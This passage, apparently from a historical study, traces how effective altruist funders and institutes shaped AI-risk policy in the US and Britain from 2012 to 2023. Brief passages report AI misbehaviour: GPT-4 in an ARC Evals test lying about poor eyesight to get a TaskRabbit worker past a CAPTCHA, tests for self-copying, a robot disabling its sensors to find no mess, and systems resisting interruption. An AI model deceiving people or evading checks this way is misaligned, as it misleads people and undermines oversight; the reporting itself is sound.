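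Programmers can choose what happens at the second step, and in 2012 nearly all software worked as a tool or could easily be made into one. Karnofsky expected the same of general AI. A tool would have no motive to deceive, and people could use it to work out how to make an agent safe.

Some of the people Karnofsky had debated answered that rivals would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. He replied that programmers reckless enough to do that would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was better security. His reply holds only if nobody but the reckless would build agents. A company might let its software act by itself because customers are tired of approving every step, and that company might well adopt a safety method if offered one.

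His other complaints were about the institute as a charity. He saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to their task, and thought that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving it. He also rejected the common argument that even an infinitesimal chance of the institute being right would justify a donation. But he called reducing existential risk a "fairly promising area for philanthropy" and planned to investigate it further.

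In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed that Karnofsky's objections were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing. The organisation remained informal. Open Philanthropy (2013) records a conversation in October 2013 in which Karnofsky was still asking who was doing what. Yudkowsky said his next job was to write up the field's unsolved questions quickly, perhaps posting a first version on Facebook.

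In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He argued that misuse or accidents could then be catastrophic, that few funders were working on the problem, and that useful technical and policy work was available. These arguments correspond to effective altruism's usual tests of scale, neglectedness and tractability.

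Karnofsky still did not accept the argument he had rejected in 2012. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had based their case on an infinitesimal chance of success, and for some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a mugger who gets a victim's wallet by promising an astronomical reward that the victim cannot quite rule out. A 10 per cent chance within 20 years is a different kind of claim, because it matters even without counting trillions of future people. But the estimate was a judgment, informed by friends and advisers in AI who were worried, and Karnofsky could not check it against survey data as GiveWell checks its malaria estimates.

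### The White House report and Obama's interview

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI, and in June it invited public comments. It received 161. Bostrom's institute recommended four research topics, including how to stop a learning system from resisting interruption or taking its goals too literally. Price retold the story of how Good had expressed the value of an ultraintelligent machine as a multiple of the economist Keynes's worth.

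MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces these among the responses most relevant to MIRI's concerns, and several of the others are hostile. The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, and that officials should not curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group complained about "celebrity non-experts". The Niskanen Center, a libertarian-leaning think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient, which Bostrom's argument does not require.

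There was more agreement than the tone suggests. The AAAI also wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering and to consider limiting the speed of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. Wiener had worried in 1960 that machines would act too fast for such oversight. A respondent from Boeing wrote that artificial general intelligence had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

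The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2016. The council described the intelligence explosion fairly and acknowledged that in the worst case it could cause human extinction. But it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it said, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

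This reasoning works if the danger approaches slowly and if fixing ordinary faults also prepares people for extreme ones. MIRI's Andrew Critch had questioned the second condition in his submission. He argued that researchers can build an ordinary program to see what happens and learn from its failure, but should not approach a superintelligent machine that way. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the White House's recommendations on transparency were weak because it had underestimated AI.

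The council knew the work of the institutes worried about AI risk and used some of it to support its own caution. It cited the survey by Müller and Bostrom but called the predictions highly uncertain. It also cited a paper by researchers connected with MIRI and the Oxford institute, which found that most of 95 forecasts made since 1950 had placed general AI about 20 years ahead. It listed the Puerto Rico conference as one of several attempts to predict the future of the field.

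On safety, the council relied most on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors. The paper uses the example of a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to finish sooner or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. Amodei spoke at a White House workshop, and the council quoted the paper's list of problems at length. Officials did not have to mention superintelligence to discuss machines that satisfy their goals too literally. Amodei and one of his co-authors, Paul Christiano, were also advising Open Philanthropy.

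The National Science and Technology Council recommended that one of its subcommittees monitor progress towards general AI and report to senior officials, especially about milestones. Researchers had suggested several, such as a robot that could do the full range of routine housework as well as a person. The council also asked industry to keep the government informed, and AI and safety professionals to develop AI safety engineering into a mature field. It did not propose licences or limits on research. MIRI called the result "very promising", mainly because the council had acknowledged the discussion and recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

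President Obama took a similar line in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". That depends on clear warning signs and enough time to act on them. Obama mentioned conversations with "folks like Elon Musk" and took a question about Bostrom's book.

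### The House of Commons inquiry

The British inquiry began after MPs asked ministers for a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy and ministers could not produce one. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened the inquiry in March 2016, received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May lists a joint submission from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, which the Centre for Effective Altruism ran with Bostrom's institute.

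The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) deals with long-term risk mainly in its introduction. The MPs noted there that experts disagreed about whether and when general AI might arrive, and quoted a warning from Hawking and his co-authors that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". They then turned to jobs, biased algorithms, privacy, driverless cars and autonomous weapons. They quoted the Global Priorities Project's reassuring view on employment that new jobs, now unimaginable, might replace the lost ones, as had happened in the industrial revolution.

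Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, gave evidence in person. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, he urged governments not to act on an unstated assumption that AI's capabilities had a clear upper limit. The MPs quoted him on more immediate matters, such as medical privacy and the difficulty of understanding how a machine had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go.

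The committee's main recommendation on governance was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, to establish principles for developing and using AI and advise ministers on any regulation needed to limit its progress. The joint submission had asked for a similar commission, like Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation. But Nesta, an innovation charity with no particular tie to effective altruism, had already proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February, before the inquiry opened. UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* dates the government's response to January 2017. Ministers did not set up the commission.

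### How much came from effective altruism

Most of the money came from Musk, whose gift was more than eight times Open Philanthropy's contribution to the same competition. Karnofsky made AI a major priority 16 months after Musk's pledge, so that decision cannot have caused the Puerto Rico conference, the open letter or the gift. Private donations were also small compared with public spending. The National Science and Technology Council estimated that the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

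The scientists who made the subject respectable were also mostly outsiders to the movement. Rees had his own long-standing concerns, and Hawking and Russell had reputations that owed nothing to the movement's charities. But because these scientists were so prominent, critics were beginning to see fear of AI as a concern of powerful men.

Effective altruists have a better claim to have influenced some of the wording in the British report. Cotton-Barratt told MPs that Britain was "world-leading" in studying these questions and had the "intellectual leadership", referring to a research community that included his own institute. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee evidently adopted his description, concluding that Britain was "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI and well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership". But the description flattered the country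 as well as the researchers, and accepting it committed nobody to a policy on superintelligence.

Both governments would probably have examined AI in 2016 without any of these people. The White House cited rapid technical progress, noting that the best system's error rate on a popular image-recognition test had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015. The MPs mentioned DeepMind's victory at Go in March 2016. Without the institutes and their sponsors, the two reports might have left out superintelligence or mentioned it only briefly in connection with films.

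Bostrom deserves much of the credit for its inclusion. His book gave Musk, who recommended it publicly in August 2014, and many others a systematic version of an argument that had been scattered across websites and old journals. Bostrom had founded his institute before the movement had a name, but by 2016 it was running a joint policy project with the Centre for Effective Altruism. If he counts as an effective altruist, the movement supplied the most influential statement of the argument. Otherwise, its main contributions before Open Philanthropy began making large AI grants were part of the evidence to a Commons committee and about a sixth of the money awarded in one research competition.

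## Grants, think tanks and trained staff, 2017 to 2022

By the end of 2016 officials in Washington and London had acknowledged the fear of superintelligence, but neither government had based a policy on it. Open Philanthropy had just made AI risk a major priority, and over the next six years it funded people who could advise governments when the subject came up again. Its grants supported research institutes and fellowships that trained staff, some of whom took posts where officials wrote AI policy. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was trying to build advanced AI.

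### A think tank for security officials

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University in Washington to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, investigated the grant. The new think tank would advise officials on how emerging technologies affect national and international security, starting with AI. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy wrote that rapid progress would increase demands for government action, and that the effects of this action would depend on details that were hard to foresee. It wanted officials to have good advisers by then, and it did not name a particular policy for the advisers to promote.

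Open Philanthropy also agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that security officials often concentrated on technological superiority as if it were the same as security. A country with the best weapons can still have an accident with them, or enter an arms race in which each side is tempted to strike first. Open Philanthropy feared that the single-minded pursuit of superiority would make these dangers much worse.

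Most of CSET's founding staff came from institutions that officials already trusted. William Hannas had been a leading CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had the clearest link to CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, where she had been an analyst. She had then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. CSET also planned to prepare its staff and students for "key roles within the policy community", so it aimed from the start to send people into government.

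Open Philanthropy admitted that the grant might go wrong. Nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well, so it might be too early for useful advice. By drawing attention to AI, CSET might also bring on heavy regulation too soon, which Open Philanthropy thought could do harm. Critics later accused Open Philanthropy's grantees of wanting too much regulation. The plan also depended on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left. He moved to the White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET.

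A further $8 million from January 2021 brought Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET to about $102 million. An article on CSET's website gives the last grant as $42 million, but also puts the total above $100 million. CSET had other donors, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million in March 2022 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying that CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. That may well be true, but a donor who provides nearly all of an institute's money has little need to dictate its conclusions, having already chosen the subject and approved of the director.

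### Jason Matheny and the chip controls

Matheny had been close to both effective altruism and government for years. He had worked at the World Bank and at Bostrom's institute at Oxford University, and had co-founded New Harvest, a charity that promotes meat grown without animals. He then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American spy agencies, and became its director. In 2016 he co-led the White House's strategic plan for AI research, and in 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He therefore already had access to officials when Open Philanthropy funded an institute for him to run. Open Philanthropy believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost.

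MeriTalk's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists the posts he held simultaneously at the White House: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subjects at the National Security Council, and a deputy director of the science office that had run the 2016 AI workshops. The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024) describes him as the "go-to guy" for explaining to the administration how advances in technology affected national security. He became head of RAND in July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). RAND, one of the government's best-known outside advisers, received large grants from Open Philanthropy the following year.

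Matheny also hired Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports this from papers released under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and non-profit organisations. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his time in the White House, although Open Philanthropy had financed CSET.

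On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced new controls on exports of AI and semiconductor technology to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the controls stopped American designers such as Nvidia from selling China their high-end AI chips. In Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis blames longtermists for the policy. He points out that Matheny had urged Congress in September 2020 to adopt controls on chip-making equipment together with allied countries. Saif Khan had argued for controls in several CSET papers before joining the National Security Council in April 2021. Buchanan also helped design the controls.

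Davis could also have cited other links. Tarun Chhabra, who was the National Security Council's senior director for technology in September 2022 (Brookings 2022), had co-written a CSET paper two years earlier. That December, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls discussed them at an event CSET hosted.

This is probably the period's best example of a path from grant to policy. Researchers at CSET proposed a measure, several of its former staff took the relevant government jobs, and the government then did something similar. It is weaker evidence that concern about existential risk produced the measure. The administration justified the controls by China's use of supercomputers to design weapons and watch its citizens, which had long worried security officials. Matheny had also left the White House four months before the announcement. Officials who had never heard of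 longtermism had good reason to want the controls, though CSET's staff may have influenced their design and timing.

The chip controls are also hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's reasons for founding CSET. Open Philanthropy had wanted officials to be less preoccupied with superiority, but the best-known achievement of CSET's former staff was a policy to preserve America's lead. Defenders reply that CSET's early research corrected exaggerated beliefs in Washington about China's progress, and so reduced the pressure to race. Some people may also favour the controls for safety's sake, on the theory that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. But this works only if the leader slows down when it matters, which the controls cannot guarantee.

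The Washington Examiner raises a different suspicion, noting that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in the AI company Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. The newspaper concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told it that he had complied with all the ethics rules and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The released documents, as the newspaper describes them, do not show Moskovitz or Anthropic asking either man for anything.

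### The first fellows

CSET was for people who were already credible as security experts. Open Philanthropy also wanted to bring in newcomers, and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, which had started inside Bostrom's institute, was one place that trained them. An early Open Philanthropy grant of $450,000 paid for visits by three researchers. In December 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended over $2.5 million more for research and what Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building* calls a "talent pipeline". These grants were small compared with CSET's, but people who had spent time at the Oxford centre later went to Washington. They included Toner and Carrick Flynn, the centre's former assistant director, who wrote for CSET on export controls and then ran for Congress.

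In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for its own fellowship in Washington. It expected most fellows to have no experience of policy work, so it arranged training first. Fellows going to think tanks and federal agencies would study part-time for eight weeks, about seven hours a week, and spend a weekend in Washington. Those going to Congress would train there full-time for three weeks. The organisers would then introduce them to offices that might take them, coach them for interviews, and provide mentors once they started. Congressional fellows could expect to research policy, prepare for hearings and help draft legislation.

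Offices had good reason to accept fellows, because few had technical staff and a fellow cost them nothing. In 2020, fellows of TechCongress, an older programme of the same kind, received an average of seven offers each. A donor with suitable candidates could therefore place them without having to persuade any legislator that AI was dangerous.

The money came to $2,869,940, which Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* dates to January 2022. Divided among 15 fellows, that is about $191,000 each, although some of it went to host organisations and running costs. The places where the fellows went are more modest than the programme's later reputation suggests:

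| Type of host | Fellows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 10 | Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment, CSET |
| Federal agencies | 3 | The Pentagon, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Congress | 2 | Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee |

Five of the 15 worked on biosecurity, so only ten were there for AI.

The non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service soon took over the programme. Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022. But Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, told Politico that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants until they could set up their own organisation, and that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said the institute did not select applicants for their belief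 in long-term AI risk.

These denials are complicated by a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The biographies it published show a mixed group. Three of the first 15 fellows had worked at organisations that study existential or long-term risk. Michael Yang had researched algorithmic fairness, and Krystal Jackson had worked on bias in AI and organised for Data for Black Lives. Max Katz, who went to Heinrich's office, was an astrophysicist from the chip company Nvidia. Biographies can't reveal private beliefs, but the fellows don't seem to have been chosen because they feared extinction.

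### A British counterpart

Britain had a smaller network of the same kind. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, published *Future Proof* in June 2021. The report, which Giving What We Can co-founder Toby Ord helped write, urged ministers to prepare for dangers from AI and engineered diseases. In its National AI Strategy that September, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence.

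The term "non-aligned" came from people who worried about superintelligence, so somebody familiar with their work probably influenced the sentence, though not necessarily the think tank. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had been making the same case to officials since before the Commons inquiry, and DeepMind, whose founders took the risk seriously, was based in London. Most of the strategy was about investment, skills and getting businesses to use AI. But the government itself had now acknowledged the danger, five years after a committee of MPs had mentioned it mainly in an introduction.

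### A seat at OpenAI and a stake in Anthropic

Government advisers could do little about how companies designed their systems, so Open Philanthropy wanted influence inside a laboratory. When OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, asked it to fund safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. It would give $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

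In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably affect the outcome far more than organisations that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment and future policy problems. The grant was large for the field. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant that October of $3.75 million over three years to Yudkowsky's institute, an eighth of what OpenAI received.

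Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI more than money. A funder known for its concern about AI risk was publicly backing an organisation that also made AI more capable, and so vouching for it as a safety project. He called this "mutual validation". Open Philanthropy disclosed that its advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who now worked at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could then discount Open Philanthropy's judgment of OpenAI, but they still had no independent judgment to rely on.

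The grant may also have helped speed up the technology it was meant to make safer. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion, one contributor who had gone over the history with Karnofsky was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the money. The contributor thought it would probably have had to raise funds again sooner, or its other backers would have given more. Another contributor compared ambitious AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of a spectacular result.

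The size of the effect then depends on how much other money OpenAI could get. If it had no other money, 30 draws would give it a 26 per cent chance of success. If it could already afford 300 draws, its chance would be 95 per cent, and another 30 would add just over one percentage point. OpenAI's founding donors had promised up to $1 billion, so the second case seems closer to the truth, provided they would have paid.

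Karnofsky's achievements on the board are harder to judge. The contributor who defended the grant credited him with "holding space" for concerns about safety and governance, but admitted that anyone's counterfactual influence in a boardroom is difficult to establish. Toner, by then at CSET, joined the board in 2021.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first big fundraising round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz bought shares, whereas Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant with no claim on profits. He told Politico that he invested for the same purpose as he gave to charity, and that any returns would go back into his charitable work. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Scribner (2026), in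 *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

### A community that trains its own experts

By 2022 a person could learn about AI risk in a student group, study it at Oxford, work on it in Washington and then join an AI laboratory, meeting many of the same people along the way. Ahmed and colleagues studied the culture that connected these places. They examined four kinds of activity to understand how the community produces and spreads what it counts as knowledge.

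Career advice and online forums come first because they are how people are recruited. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Discussions about how to do the most good persuade her to work on AI risk. She takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads about how to make the models safer on the same forums through which she was recruited.

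Forecasts make the work urgent, since someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a reason to change careers now. Research papers turn a general fear into technical problems that a newcomer can work on. Prize competitions pay for answers to questions that the community thinks are important. In September 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments about AI that would greatly change its estimates of the danger. The offer rewarded disagreement, but the largest prizes depended on how far the fund's staff changed their minds, so critics had to argue in terms the staff found persuasive.

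Ahmed and colleagues think that these activities reinforce one another and combine moral convictions with factual claims. They call the result an epistemic community, but unlike most political scientists they do not require its members to have recognised expertise. The study deliberately describes only this community and not others such as AI ethics (research and advocacy on the harms of systems already in use). It therefore can't show that AI safety is more uniform than other small fields, where people also read the same papers and hire one another's students.

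Some evidence from outside the study supports the worry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which funders, researchers and laboratory staff are often friends, housemates or couples. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the fashion for one kind of research to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers.

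In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent test of its main claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. The sample was tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but he calculated that, allowing for chance, probably no more than about 28 per cent of such papers cite independent checks.

People in the field reply that they had little choice but to rely on sympathetic donors and set up their own institutions, because most academics long regarded their subject as fringe and federal agencies had limited interest in it. They also say that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer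 science is also not very reliable, since overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. The forums, by contrast, offer quick and detailed criticism.

These are good reasons for posting a paper before review, but a less convincing excuse for never having outsiders check it afterwards. Criticism on a forum comes mostly from people who already accept the forum's assumptions. This matters for policy because an official may consult a think tank, a fellow and a laboratory scientist and believe she has heard three independent opinions, when all three learned the subject from the same few sources.

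### FTX

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a much richer donor, seemed ready to expand all of this. He had gone into finance to earn money to give away, partly on MacAskill's advice, and had made a fortune from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In February his foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Yudkowsky's institute, headed the fund, and MacAskill advised it. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million, more than CSET had received from Open Philanthropy in three years. In April FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic, four times what the company had raised in its first big round.

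Bankman-Fried tried a more direct route into politics than institutes and fellowships, publicly giving about $40 million in the 2022 election cycle, mostly to Democrats. A political committee he financed spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn, the former Oxford and CSET researcher, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. Flynn campaigned on preventing pandemics and lost in May to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. The committee spent several times as much supporting him as Open Philanthropy had spent on its first class of fellows, two of whom were working in the Senate that summer.

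In early November, customers who doubted that FTX was solvent rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to cover his trading firm's losses and to pay for investments and political donations. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Organisations that had planned around grants the fund had promised did not get the money, and some that had already received grants feared that the bankruptcy lawyers would demand them back.

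The scandal also discredited the movement's best-known donor and embarrassed the philosophers who had praised him. It did less damage to the network in Washington, because CSET and the fellowship relied mainly on Open Philanthropy, whose money came from Facebook shares. Their people kept their posts. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing.

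## The open letters of 2023 and the British safety summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022, while effective altruists were still dealing with the collapse of FTX. The movement's reputation had never been worse, but a mass audience soon heard about the danger it had spent years trying to publicise. By the end of May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly compared the risk from AI with that of nuclear war, and the British prime minister had discussed "existential threats" with them. In November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety.

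### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT differed from earlier advances because ministers and journalists could try it for themselves. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to prepare the British summit, later explained to MPs why such models worried the government. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) that GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment generally produced more capable models, but nobody, including the makers, could predict what a particular model would be able to do.

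OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it, with some outside help. The outside testers included ARC Evals, part of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy. ARC Evals checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Bostrom had discussed resource-gathering machines as a thought experiment in 2014. ARC Evals found that GPT-4 could not do these things, but in one exercise, with prompting from the researchers, it got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, after claiming to have poor eyesight.

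### The pause letter

At the end of March, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with outsiders auditing compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

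OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The letter's signatories replied, "That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. Reuters, citing the European Union's transparency register, reported that the institute's main funder was Elon Musk's foundation and that its other supporters included Founders Pledge, an effective altruist charity in London. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, had also given the institute a very large amount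 of cryptocurrency in 2021. Effective altruists therefore helped fund the organisation behind the letter, but the largest known sums came from two technology billionaires.

Within days the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total eventually passed 31,000. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, highlighted Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, none of whom owed his reputation to effective altruism. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters had added the names of some people who had never signed.

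The letter cites work by Bostrom, but also a well-known paper that Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher in AI ethics, co-wrote on the harms of language models. This did not persuade critics who thought talk of extinction distracted from those harms. The institute replied that it was also worried about discrimination, lost jobs and the concentration of economic power, and that people could work on all these dangers at once.

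No major developer announced a pause. A pause would have been costly for the companies, and the men who ran the leading ones did not sign the letter. Musk, who did sign, had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, that same month. The institute claimed that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press its members for faster progress on AI ethics. Advocates have an interest in making such claims, but the letter certainly prompted public discussion.

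### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after a decade there so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, then 75, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and done as much as anyone to develop the methods behind ChatGPT. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or its competitors before he resigned. He said Google had behaved responsibly.

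Hinton had thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind partly because he concluded that digital minds might be better at learning than biological ones. A person can pass on knowledge only slowly, through speech or writing, while thousands of identical copies of a neural network can each study different data and then share everything they have learned by copying the numbers that encode it.

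Hinton's endorsement was unusually valuable to people worried about AI risk. The Asilomar panel of 2009 had represented the field's experts when it expressed scepticism about loss of control, but nobody could now say that the experts shared that view. Hinton had no career in the movement, and he had left a job at one of the companies that might profit from exaggerating AI's power. His change of mind doesn't prove him right, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and worked at Meta, thought such fears absurd.

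On 30 May Hinton and Bengio joined hundreds of others in signing a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. Open Philanthropy had given the center several million dollars, and FTX had also supported it before collapsing, so its financial ties to effective altruism were much closer than those of the Future of Life Institute.

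The signatories were a more varied group. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the following among them:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig
- The cryptographer Martin Hellman, another Turing Award winner
- Professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology
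- Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia

The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the false signatures that had embarrassed the pause letter's organizers. It noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

The statement attracted company bosses partly because it did not ask them to do anything. People could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent or one in a thousand, and whether they wanted a moratorium or only a research programme. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound very powerful. Marketing could explain why Altman signed, but it does little to explain why Hellman or a pandemic specialist did.

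### Britain changes its emphasis

On 29 March, just as the pause letter was becoming news, the British government published a white paper on AI regulation. In it, the government promised a "pro-innovation" approach in which existing regulators would apply a few general principles, with no new regulator for AI. In April ministers committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after large general-purpose systems such as GPT-4. According to a ministerial statement to Parliament, the taskforce was originally meant to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI".

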